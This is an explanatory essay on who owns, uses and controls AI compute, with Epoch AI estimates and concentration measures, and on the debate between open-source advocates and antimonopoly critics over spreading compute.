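# Widely Distributed Compute as a Check on Concentrated AI Power

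## Who owns and uses AI compute today

Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to build and run AI systems. Most of it consists of specialised chips in data centres, and a few companies own most of those chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some critics of this concentration propose dispersal, which means spreading control over compute among many independent holders so that no small group of firms or states can dominate through AI.

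### What the chips do and who makes them

An AI chip is a processor specialised for the huge volume of parallel arithmetic that AI models require. The main examples are Nvidia's Blackwell and Hopper chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Developers use these chips for training, experiments and inference. In training, an algorithm adjusts a model's billions of numerical parameters until the model's outputs fit a large body of data. In experiments, researchers try out designs, data and methods, mostly in smaller runs, before they commit to a full training run. Inference means running a finished model each time somebody asks it a question or sets it a task.

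Final training runs use a modest share of the chips, though they get most of the public attention. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, split its compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development in 2025. In 2024, research and development took the larger share, and most of that went to experiments.

AI compute depends on several layers of companies. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) attributes over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use to Nvidia-designed chips. Most chip designers have no factories and send their designs to the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes nearly all leading AI chips and joins them to high-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Chipmakers need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines for the finest etching, and only the Dutch company ASML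 builds them. Huawei, which US export controls cut off from TSMC, relies on a separate manufacturing chain.

Cloud companies come next. They fill data centres with chips and rent out the capacity. The largest data centre owners are called hyperscalers, which here means the five companies named above. Smaller AI-focused clouds, such as CoreWeave, are called neoclouds. Frontier developers, the companies and laboratories that train the most capable general models, come last in the chain.

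Some firms operate at several layers. Google designs chips, rents out capacity and trains its own Gemini models. Meta owns a large fleet of AI chips and trains models but has no cloud business. OpenAI and Anthropic train frontier models, for now almost entirely on rented hardware.

### Who owns the chips

No public register of AI chips exists, so Epoch has to infer who holds them. It first uses company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports to estimate how many chips each designer has sold. It then uses vendors' disclosures and buyers' capital spending to allocate those chips to buyers. Because each input is uncertain, Epoch runs a Monte Carlo model, which draws the inputs at random many times, and reports the median result with a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

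Adding up unlike chips requires a common unit. An H100-equivalent counts any chip by its performance relative to one Nvidia H100, a chip that Nvidia released in 2022:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of that chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

A seventh-generation TPU performs about 2.3 times as many such operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100s. The unit is based on manufacturers' specifications and leaves out memory and the links between chips, both of which matter for inference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year on an index that accounts for both, while plain compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

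On this measure, Google leads by a wide margin. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that it has around 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of those are TPUs, with a confidence interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. In-house chips partly explain why the five hyperscalers' share of compute is so high, since these companies accounted for only around half of Nvidia's flagship AI chip revenue in 2023–2025, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

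Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that "ownership" here means control of the hardware, which is looser than the accounting sense. A data centre that a technology firm shares with outside investors may therefore still count as that firm's. Rented capacity counts for the cloud company, not the tenant. The totals are also based on sales, so they can include chips not yet in use, as a chip may wait weeks or months between delivery and first use.

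Epoch has no full breakdown of the owners outside the big five, but thinks neoclouds are probably the most important. The others include businesses that buy their own machines, national laboratories and "sovereign AI" projects, Nvidia's term for investments supported by governments outside the United States. Sovereign projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, though companies appear to own most of that hardware too. The public sector once held a much larger share of compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) examined some 500 large systems and found that companies' share of total performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The data cover only 10–20% of world capacity, so the direction is more reliable than the exact percentages.

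### Who uses them

The distribution looks different when Epoch counts compute by the developer that uses it, whoever owns it. For OpenAI, Epoch starts from the electrical capacity the company has disclosed, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and converts that into an estimated number of chips. For the other developers, it relies more on financial filings, analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centres. The figures below are for December 2025 and cover training, experiments and inference combined.

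| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders cannot see how Google and Meta divide their chips. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. DeepMind shares the rest with other internal work, such as the recommender systems that choose which content and advertisements people see. OpenAI, which owns very little hardware, may therefore have had slightly more compute available than DeepMind, even though Google owns more AI compute than any other company in the world.

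The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) had already concluded in May 2026, from rougher numbers, that the five developers together probably used under half of the world's AI compute. That is likely but not certain, because their share depends on how many chips were running, which has to be estimated. Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but not all of them were in operation. If buyers take one quarter to install what they receive, about 16 million were running and the five developers' share was 38%. If they take two quarters, about 12 million were running and the share was roughly half.

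The rest of the compute served cloud customers, recommender systems, smaller developers of language models, and work in fields such as biology and robotics. Some of it ran open-weight models, whose developers have published the parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run and modify them.

Leading developers' share of the world's AI compute may grow. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world total tripled in 2025. In an illustration by Epoch, two developers that hold 20% of world compute quadruple their capacity each year while the total triples, so they hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch calls this naïve, and the two developers would have to outbid everyone else for chips that are already under long contracts. Still, the use of compute could become as concentrated as its ownership within a few years, even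 if the data centres don't change hands.

### Where the chips are

All five hyperscalers are American, and most of the hardware is in the United States. The newest national figures are in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records and data on domestic production. According to that report, 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips, which leaves about 18% for all other countries combined. Pilz and colleagues, using data on individual machines, had found a similar American share of 75% in March 2025, with 15% for China.

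These shares are by location. Epoch estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025. Smuggled chips probably account for much of the gap between the location and ownership figures, since the ownership estimate leaves them out. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by then, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the compute in the country.

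Neither percentage includes the machines that Chinese firms rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates all the compute available to China, including chips that its companies use remotely. Two separate methods both gave about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but ChinaTalk is confident in its estimate only to within an order of magnitude.

### How concentrated is that?

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. The calculation squares each firm's percentage share of a market and adds the squares:

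HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, a monopoly scores 10,000 and a market split equally among a hundred firms scores 100. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it, so a score of 2,500 corresponds to four firms. US antitrust agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

Cloud computing falls below that line. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint that scores each layer of the AI supply chain, gave cloud infrastructure 1,410 based on 2025 revenues and called it moderately concentrated. For the third quarter of 2026, the market-research firm Synergy gave Amazon 26% of cloud revenue, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, as reported in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). The squares of those shares sum to 1,293. ChannelNews' *Le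 marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) lists smaller shares of 4% each for Oracle and Alibaba, 3% for SpaceX, and 2% each for CoreWeave and Anthropic, which add 49. The total is about 1,340, equivalent to a market of seven or eight equal firms.

Cloud revenue is a poor proxy for AI compute, as Akimitsu acknowledges. AI services bring in only about a third of it, and chips that Meta or Google keep for their own products earn none. Even so, ownership of compute does not score much higher than cloud revenue. Epoch's figures give Google 25% of compute and the other four hyperscalers 46% combined. The five together would score about 1,150 if those four held equal shares, and about 1,690 if the 46% were split as unevenly as possible without any of them passing Google (25%, 21% and nothing for the other two). The many owners of the remaining 29% add little in either case.

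So the contrast comes mostly from the choice of measure. Squaring gives much more weight to a single dominant firm than to a group of mid-sized firms. One company with 71% of a market would score 5,041, while five with 14.2% each would score 1,008 in total. Competition authorities use the index to pick out markets where a merger deserves scrutiny, and five large rivals may well compete on price. The combined share shows how few boards of directors would have to act together to direct most of the world's AI compute, which is a more political question.

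The index also depends on whether shares are counted by firm or by country. Counted by country, the American and Chinese shares of located compute alone give 72² + 10², or about 5,280. Dividing the hyperscalers' chips among a hundred American companies would sharply lower the index for firms but leave the index for countries unchanged. Further up the supply chain, the scores are high on any reading. Akimitsu gives 4,174 for high-bandwidth memory, 8,100 for the advanced packaging that joins memory and processor, and the maximum of 10,000 for ASML's lithography machines. Even a large number of new compute owners would still be buying from those suppliers.

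### Ownership, access and control

"Spreading compute" can mean spreading ownership, access or control. Ownership is possession of the chips, with the power to sell them or put them to another use. Access is the ability to run work on the chips, whether by owning them, renting them or receiving an allocation from a parent company. Control is the power to permit, refuse or stop jobs on the chips.

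A company often has only one or two of the three. Anthropic has access to more than a million H100-equivalents but owns very few. Google DeepMind is part of Google, the world's largest owner of AI compute, but Epoch AI points out that it cannot use a large portion of Google's chips because Google rents them to other firms or assigns them to other work. When Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, OpenAI receives some of the revenue but does not operate the machines. Epoch leaves that capacity out of OpenAI's total; including it might raise the total by around a quarter.

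Policies also differ in whether they spread access, ownership or control. Subsidised cloud time for universities would spread access but not ownership. A law forbidding cloud companies to turn away lawful customers would take some control from the owners without changing who owns the chips. A programme that helped hundreds of towns buy their own clusters would spread ownership and some of the control that comes with it, although a small cluster isn't enough to train a frontier model.

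Supporters of spreading compute widely argue that the few firms and states with enough of it to train or run frontier models at scale could come to dominate everyone else, and that many independent holders would keep them in check. Opponents reply that safety agreements, pauses and outside oversight are feasible only while few actors can build the most capable systems, so spreading compute out would give up the best chance of slowing or stopping AI development when it matters.

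## The open-source case for spreading compute

Open-source advocates argue that power over AI is safest when many people hold some of it. Most of them use "open source" loosely, for any model with open weights ("weights" is another name for parameters). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The gravest danger from advanced AI is that one person, company, government or AI system will control it.
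2. People's values conflict, so no single controller can serve everyone, however good its intentions.
3. People and institutions with competing interests check one another, provided that none is far stronger than the rest.
4. Society should therefore spread powerful AI widely.
5. AI runs on compute, so society should spread compute as well.

The open-source case depends mostly on the claim that rivals check one another. If that claim is false, a monopoly on AI may still be dangerous, but spreading AI is dangerous too. Some advocates think publishing models is enough, while others want to spread the hardware as well.

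### Zuckerberg's balance of power

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, makes the argument in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated August 10, 2026. He expects people to be using superintelligence (AI beyond human capacity) within the next few years. He writes that some developers think AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power is safe. He replies that trusting an absolute power to provide for humanity has not worked out well in the past. Axios' *Zuckerberg*, based on an interview he gave before the essay was published, quotes him as "more worried about centralization" than about the specific risks others raise.

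Zuckerberg also rejects the hope that researchers, given enough time, could align a single benevolent superintelligence, meaning get it to pursue the goals that people intend. "Humanity is not a monoculture," he writes. People would make different trade-offs on important issues, so any single system would have to put some people's values ahead of others'. Better engineering can't fix that, because the disagreement is among people. He would instead align each agent with its own user, within legal and safety limits. But when those agents conflict, one side will still prevail, usually the stronger one, so much depends on how evenly power is balanced among them.

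He supports his claim that rivals check one another with three thought experiments, each of which keeps the capability fixed and changes only how many people have it. If one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when wrong on the merits. If everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today, when one side often has more skill and money. One person with a superintelligent cybersecurity system could break into almost any computer system, but if everyone had one, people would use it to find and repair weaknesses everywhere. One business with superintelligence would outcompete all the others, but a market in which everyone had it would be more dynamic than today's. The examples assume that defenders can keep pace with attackers, which is more plausible in a courtroom, where a judge hears both sides, than on a computer network.

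Zuckerberg wants the public to have enough compute that no institution can dominate, and legitimate defenders to have enough more that criminals lose. In a free society, he writes, people have tools they can misuse, but the police and the military have more weapons and better intelligence. With AI, these defenders would also have more compute. On this account, compute decides the contest, because both sides may be running the same models and the side with more compute could get much more out of them. He is vague about quantities, but says that Meta, other frontier developers and like-minded cloud companies should commit the "significant majority" of their compute to people's individual goals. He concedes that a self-improving AI might upset the balance with only a fraction of the world's compute.

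His proposal would spread access to compute without changing who owns it. Meta would offer free versions to billions of people and sell further use through an auction, which he expects to keep prices low and direct capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable. But an auction measures value by what bidders will pay, so richer users would get more. Meta would also keep the data centres and the power to set terms. Open weights reduce that control somewhat, because users can run a published model elsewhere. Meta has resumed publishing weights with a model called Muse Glimmer, and Axios reports that it planned to release a version of its larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks.

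Meta gains commercially from this philosophy, and Zuckerberg even writes that the balance will favour individuals if Meta's principles lead. The argument therefore deserves close scrutiny, but people with no stake in Meta had made many of the same points three years earlier.

### Howard and Buterin

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, argues against a 2023 white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for the most capable models. He contends that such rules would create the concentration of power that makes AI dangerous. He reasons that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never cause harm, just as nobody can for a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must therefore limit the public to a restricted service, such as a chat window. The people who hold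 the full model can still study its weights, retrain it for any purpose and use it to build better models, so their lead grows.

Outsiders would then have strong reasons to steal the weights or to train their own model, which Howard estimated would cost about $100 million. He expected the "haves" to include large companies, governments and organised crime, with everyone else limited to the narrow services they permitted. He called this outcome the Dislightenment, a reversal of the Enlightenment idea that ordinary people could be trusted with education and the vote. He also warned of a new feudal order in which compute would be the most valuable commodity, "owned by an elite few". He proposed instead to regulate harmful uses, require disclosure when somebody connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and leave model development open. He reasoned that most people are not malicious, so wide access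 would put far more talent to work on defence than on attack.

Two of Howard's assumptions look weaker now. He thought society had time, citing an estimate that transformative general AI had less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043. Zuckerberg, who is on the same side of the argument, now expects superintelligence within a few years. Howard also observed that even the smallest company on a list of the world's 2,000 largest could afford $100 million for a training run. Konwinski (2026), a co-founder of the software company Databricks, writes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that the full cost of a new frontier model had reached billions of dollars by 2026. He shares Howard's distrust of concentrated authority, and adds that the universities behind many of the field's breakthroughs can barely get compute at frontier scale. Fewer organisations can now afford to become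 "haves", which makes Howard's fear more pressing and his remedy of open development harder to carry out.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has a similar distrust of central power, though he came to it differently. Fortune (2023) described his late-2023 essay "My techno-optimism" as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin called his programme d/acc, short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He proposed speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and choosing those that don't give more power to a central authority.

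In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) qualifies the claim that rivals check one another and criticises enthusiasts for "decentralised AI" who neglect defence. Where attack is easier than defence, he argues, spreading capability may prevent one faction's dictatorship, but it leaves a constant risk of catastrophe and gives somebody the chance to pose as a protector and then stay in charge for good. He therefore wants investment in the defences that a hostile AI would have to overcome: secure computers, protection against engineered diseases, and tools that help people resist manipulation.

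He also accepts that this work may be too slow for the pace of AI development. He would first turn to legal liability for those who use, deploy or develop AI. If that proved too weak, he would support the capability to cut the world's available compute by about 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. One way is to build a trusted chip into every piece of industrial-scale AI hardware. The hardware would stop unless it received signatures each week from three major international bodies, at least one of them independent of any military. The same signatures would unlock every machine, so nobody could exempt a favoured company or army.

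Buterin thus combines dispersed technology with a central off switch. He argues that the switch would bind everyone equally, unlike a plan in which the United States wins the race and then dictates limits to China. He exempts consumer devices to avoid putting kill switches in people's laptops, but a pause of this kind reaches less of the world's compute the more of it sits in small private machines. He calls the scheme a temporary stopgap, since he expects a laptop to do within about five years what takes a supercomputer today.

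### What to spread, and among whom

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, made the case in terms of culture. In a March 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he predicted that AI assistants would mediate nearly all the information people receive. If a few companies owned those assistants, they would control everyone's information diet, a danger he ranked above AI's others. He argued that democracies need many assistants, just as they need a varied press. His remedy was mainly open weights, which would let communities with different languages and values build their own assistants by adapting existing models.

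Clément Delangue, co-founder of Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing AI models, has made an economic version of the argument. He told a US House committee in June 2023 that open science and open-source AI distribute the gains from the technology by allowing hundreds of thousands of small companies to build with it. Prime Intellect's *$15M to Build The Open Superintelligence Stack* (2025) also lists him as an investor in the start-up, which runs a marketplace for AI chips and has trained a ten-billion-parameter model on machines across three continents.

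Vincent Weisser, one of Prime Intellect's founders, makes the most ambitious proposal for hardware. In a 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Distributed Training, Decentralized AI*, he said the biggest risk was that a few states and technology giants would capture superintelligence, and he thought a single world government was a more likely danger than the catastrophes it might be meant to prevent. He wants a market in which anyone can contribute idle chips, earn money from them and own a share of the models they help train. Prime Intellect itself buys little hardware, and he compares it to Airbnb. Such a market lets small owners sell capacity, but it puts chips into new hands only if the income persuades more people to buy them.

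The advocates also differ over whom they want to empower. Zuckerberg writes mostly about individuals, LeCun about cultures and political communities, and Delangue about small companies. In 2025 Weisser spoke of anyone in the world joining in, but his company, Prime Intellect, has since turned towards business customers. Its July 2026 funding announcement, *$130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack*, promises firms ownership of the process by which they improve their models. Eugene Cheah, who runs the model-hosting company Featherless.ai and wrote TechRadar's *Why open source AI is worth fighting for*, wants "sovereign AI", with businesses and governments running models under their own jurisdiction.

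These aims can conflict. A government with its own data centres depends less on American companies, but it may gain power over its own citizens. In his essay for Meta, Zuckerberg wants a balance among individuals and among frontier developers, but he wants the United States and its allies to be ahead of other nations. He supports export controls on chips because they slow foreign laboratories. Those controls concentrate compute by country, even if Americans share it widely among themselves.

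### Open models still need hardware

A published model does nothing until somebody runs it, and running it takes chips. At one byte per parameter, a model with 35 billion parameters takes up 35 gigabytes and fits in the 80 gigabytes of memory on a single H100, while a model with a trillion parameters needs at least 13 H100s just to hold its weights. Having chips beyond the minimum matters even more, because an organisation with a thousand times as many chips as another can run about a thousand times as many copies of the same model, and so set far more AI workers on a problem. Publishing a model therefore equalises what each copy can do, but total capability remains as uneven as the ownership of chips.

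The trend also does not favour small owners. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) contrasts it with the 1970s, when computers shrank and spread. Developers now improve AI by using more compute, data and power, so the systems are growing larger and moving into ever bigger data centres.

Howard's answer in 2023 was that the public already owned the hardware. The graphics chips in gaming computers can also train models, and Howard claimed that the world had more compute deployed for games than for AI. That may no longer be true, since AI compute has grown so quickly. He suggested that gamers could install a small program and lend their machines, as volunteers had done for scientific projects such as Folding@home, which simulates proteins. In a commentary for Fortune (2026), the founders of Gonka, a network that pools chips from many owners, make the more modest claim that an open network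 need not outperform the hyperscalers so long as it gives customers an alternative, which would limit what any one company can charge or demand. They are promoting their own product, but the logic is sound if the network is large enough for customers to move to.

Other advocates reply that most work doesn't need the largest models. In TechRadar, Cheah says companies mainly want a model suited to a specific task that they can run locally and that nobody can withdraw. Prime Intellect gives the example of Ramp, a finance company that trained a 35-billion-parameter model that beat Anthropic's Opus at searching spreadsheets. Cheah and Prime Intellect are both vendors describing their own market, and spreadsheet search is a narrow task. Still, the example shows how a firm with modest hardware can stop depending on a frontier developer for part of its work.

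Open weights also reduce the developer's power over a model, even when users have to rent the chips. Weisser told The Cognitive Revolution that many companies host the same open models and compete on price, with compute as their main cost. If one host turns a customer away, the customer can use the same model through another, which is impossible when only the developer runs it. The customer still depends on whoever owns the chips. That may matter little to a business that can choose among many hosts, but it matters a great deal to the claim that rivals check one another, because a group that rents compute can resist a hyperscaler only while some other owner is willing to supply it.

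## The antimonopoly case against concentrated compute

Antimonopoly critics start from renters' dependence on owners. They object to private power over infrastructure that everyone else needs, such as railways, telephone networks and data centres. An owner can turn customers away, overcharge them or steer them towards its own products. The critics want regulators to impose rules on the owners. Some also want more hardware under public control, while others want less large-scale AI altogether. Open-source advocates instead want to make capable AI more widely available so that rivals check one another, and many of them distrust regulators.

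These critics remain worried despite cloud computing's moderate concentration score because they look at dependencies. Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that several competing models may run on one company's cloud or one designer's chips. He calls the resulting power private governance, because a provider's terms of service can determine what customers may do, much as a law would. He sees the greatest danger where people need the service to take part in economic or social life, cannot easily replace the provider, cannot see how it makes decisions and have nobody to appeal to, so a provider's size alone would not be grounds for objection.

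### Chokepoints and scarcity

The AI Now Institute, a policy research group critical of large technology companies, traced these dependencies through the supply chain. Its report *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023) found the tightest control in chip design, chip manufacturing and cloud services. Nvidia's lead in design came partly from CUDA, the software programmers use to run general-purpose work on its chips. Developers had learned CUDA and built libraries on it, so a rival with an equally fast chip would still have had to persuade them to switch. In manufacturing, TSMC could decide whose chips to make first. Entering manufacturing was also getting harder, as the cost of a new chip factory rose from about $7 billion in 2017 to more than $20 billion by 2023.

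The chip shortage of 2023 affected even the richest firms. Microsoft listed the availability of AI chips as a risk in its annual report and reportedly rationed its own hardware. Google merged its two AI laboratories, Brain and DeepMind, mainly because they were competing for data-centre time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Congress that his company had so few chips that it would prefer fewer people to use its product.

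Nvidia had some influence over which companies got chips during the shortage. It gave early supplies of the H100 to small clouds such as CoreWeave, in which it also invested $100 million. Observers noted that it limited supplies to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which were designing chips to compete with its own. CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against its chips, and Microsoft later rented compute from it. New companies did gain compute, but a dominant supplier had chosen them for its own reasons. By 2025 CoreWeave depended almost entirely on business from Microsoft and other large technology companies, according to AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*. Growth in the number of companies that own compute is therefore weak evidence that those companies are independent.

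Vipra and Myers West also connect market structure to safety. Cloud companies that have spent billions on data centres need customers to fill them, so they rush AI products to market and try to lock users in. This matters because defenders of concentration expect a few large firms to be easier to restrain. But the report attributes the rush to the firms' incentives without comparing these firms with smaller developers, who may be in just as much of a hurry.

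Most of the report's recommendations would restrict the owners of infrastructure and leave the chips where they are. The boldest is structural separation, which would bar infrastructure owners from competing with the firms that depend on them. Vipra and Myers West would separate cloud services from model development and from chip design. They would also split chip hardware from its software, or at least require the software to work with rival chips. Owners would have to serve all customers on equal terms, as common carriers such as railways do. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have worked out how US law could impose such duties.

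Competition authorities would also challenge harmful mergers early, as the US Federal Trade Commission did when Nvidia tried to buy the chip designer Arm. A proposed ban on noncompete agreements would let scarce specialists move between employers. Proposed limits on reusing customers' data would remove an advantage of the largest clouds that smaller rivals cannot match by buying more chips.

### Scale as a choice

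Two years later, AI Now's *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) broadened the charge, describing AI itself, as companies now build it, as a concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech. Its history begins around 2012, when it became clear that existing algorithms improved greatly with more data and computing power. A few companies already had plenty of both. They hired the talent, came to dominate the leading conferences and treated scale as a proxy for progress. Brennan and colleagues conclude that pursuing ever bigger models was a choice that suited these firms, and that the field could have developed differently.

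Much of the report is about people affected by organisations' use of AI. Employers use it to monitor staff, sellers to set personalised prices and governments to enforce immigration rules, and the people affected can rarely see or contest the result. Spreading compute would do little for them, because a hundred employers with their own clusters could watch their workers as closely as one employer could.

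New developers had not loosened the large firms' hold either. OpenAI and Anthropic looked like challengers in 2023, but two years later they still relied on Microsoft, Amazon and Google for money and computing power. *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, a chapter of the AI Now Institute's 2025 report, recounts that Microsoft kept a 20% share of OpenAI's revenue even after their exclusive arrangement ended.

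The chapter's main claim is that cloud owners profit whether compute stays scarce or models become more efficient. Scarcity lets them control the supply. Greater efficiency makes each use cheaper, and people then use AI so much more that total demand for compute still rises, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. This assumes that the extra demand goes to the same clouds, but a company can instead run a small open model on its own machines.

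Other parts of the 2025 report have held up less well. Brennan and colleagues called the industry a bubble with no profitable uses in sight, and dismissed tests such as FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, as poor evidence of general ability. TelecomTV has since reported that AI drove growth in cloud services to 55% in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI, which maintains FrontierMath, declared its hardest tier saturated that September. These developments don't prove that AI is profitable or generally intelligent, but they make large-scale AI harder to dismiss. The case against private power doesn't depend on dismissing it, because the more useful these systems become, the more it matters who can withhold the compute they run on.

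### What open models leave in place

Publishing a model doesn't change who owns the hardware. *Open (For Business)*, a 2023 paper by David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, argues that the chips needed to build models, or to use them at scale, are scarce, expensive and held by a handful of companies. Those companies benefit from economies of scale, control the software that gets the most out of the chips, and sell access to everyone else. Open models can therefore bring them customers, as well as free labour from outside developers whose work they profit from. Widder and colleagues conclude that openness alone provides neither democratic access nor meaningful competition. Open Future's *Open Source, AI and the Paradox of Open* (2023) discusses and quotes their paper, and *Beyond Release* (2025) also distinguishes releasing a model from making it accessible.

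Widder and colleagues exempt individual tinkering and some private business use from their argument, and competition among the hosts of open models also weakens it somewhat. Open Future, which campaigns for openness, accepts the argument but maintains that any alternative to Big Tech must still be open. It argues that the European Union must also pay for public computing infrastructure for open developers to use.

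### Who decides the allocation

These critics could object directly to Zuckerberg's essay, since he would spread access while Meta kept its data centres. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, replied nine days later in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* (2026). Zuckerberg admits that compute will always be finite, so using it for one purpose means giving up another. Somebody must therefore decide who gets how much. Under his plan, which Goodman sums up as "trust us", the technology companies decide, and users have to rely on them to give the public the share they promise.

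She also objects that Zuckerberg fears tyranny by governments but overlooks private power, which American technology policy has long restrained. Her example is *Technologies of Freedom*, a 1980s book by the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool. Pool hoped that electronic media would spread freedom if governments didn't centralise control, much as Zuckerberg hopes AI will. But he accepted that people might not be free to use a network as they liked unless its owner was required to give them access.

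Goodman would apply the same idea to compute. Besides common-carrier duties, she suggests "civic compute credits", which would require a company building a data centre to set aside part of its capacity for nonprofits, local governments and schools to use as they choose, as US cable companies once had to reserve channels for public use. She would also make companies disclose how much compute they control, who receives it (including themselves) and on what pricing terms.

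Disclosure may be the most important of these measures, because without it no outsider could check whether Meta had given the public most of its compute. Equal terms would achieve less during a shortage, because an owner that rations by price, as in Zuckerberg's auction, favours richer customers even if it offers everyone the same terms.

Goodman overstates her case when she claims that empowerment for all "will never happen" if the hyperscalers monopolise compute. Five rivals might compete hard enough to serve most people well. Under Zuckerberg's plan, though, those people would have no right to the service and no say in how much of it they got.

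### More access or less scale

The critics disagree about whether public compute would help. In the United States, they have argued mainly about the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal programme to give researchers computing power and data they couldn't otherwise afford. Researchers did need more compute. Vipra and Myers West reported that the largest academic model had used only 1% of the compute used for the largest industrial one. A commentary in The Hill set out a plan in which the government would pay for researchers' time on commercial clouds while it built public ones for the long term.

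In *Democratize AI?* (2021), a submission to the programme's planners, the research groups AI Now Institute and Data & Society questioned whether investment in shared infrastructure was consistent with the government's commitment to challenging concentrated power. Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now, told FedScoop that without fundamental changes the programme would be "a large subsidy going directly to Big Tech". Myers West explained why in a Marketplace interview, *Who benefits from a national AI program* (2024). The original proposal consisted essentially of licensing contracts with cloud companies, the largest of which are Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

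The planners' final report called for at least 18 providers to prevent capture, but Vipra and Myers West expected the chip shortage to push the programme towards a large cloud anyway. Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* describes how cloud credits lead start-ups and academics to develop applications on top of Big Tech's own models. The sceptics could also cite Brennan and colleagues, who note that by 2024 the Biden administration had recast NAIRR, a programme meant as a counterweight to the industry, as a project for national competitiveness.

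The objection is strongest against rented capacity. France funded a public supercomputer, Jean Zay, in 2019, and the national research centre CNRS runs it. Researchers used it to train BLOOM, a large language model, without needing machine time from a hyperscaler. A government that owns a machine can decide who uses it. It still has to buy chips, so some of the money reaches the same suppliers, and public clusters are much smaller than commercial ones.

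Other critics don't want more compute for anyone. Brennan and colleagues call for innovation without AI at the centre, because they trace many of the industry's harms, including climate damage and market concentration, to scale. They are wary even of enthusiasm for small models, since Microsoft, Google and Meta have released them while continuing to build large ones. In *AI First*, the Climate and Community Institute puts its hope in local campaigns, which it says helped block or stall 48 data-centre projects, worth $156 billion, in 2025.

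Limiting the total amount of compute is a different aim from distributing it more widely. Blocking new data centres would serve the first aim, but the companies that already own most compute would keep it, and scarcity would increase their leverage over everyone else. Supporters of the two aims may also come into conflict, because a public cluster is another data centre that needs land and power.

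### Economies of scale and national strength

Defenders of the large firms reply that nobody else can build on this scale, and that any country weakening these firms will fall behind. Marciniak, one of the critics, concedes that they can mobilise resources, speed up innovation and make sophisticated tools widely available. But utilities have economies of scale too, and governments commonly regulate them for that reason. Under common-carrier rules, a company could keep its giant data centres and lose only the freedom to favour itself. Structural separation would sacrifice more, because a firm that controls its own cloud, models and software can reduce transaction costs and offer a more coherent service.

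Brennan and colleagues answer the argument about national strength by saying that companies have used talk of an AI race with China since the mid-2010s to resist regulation, including a federal data-protection law and a package of antitrust reforms in 2022. The companies' self-interest is a reason to be suspicious of their argument, but the argument could still be right.

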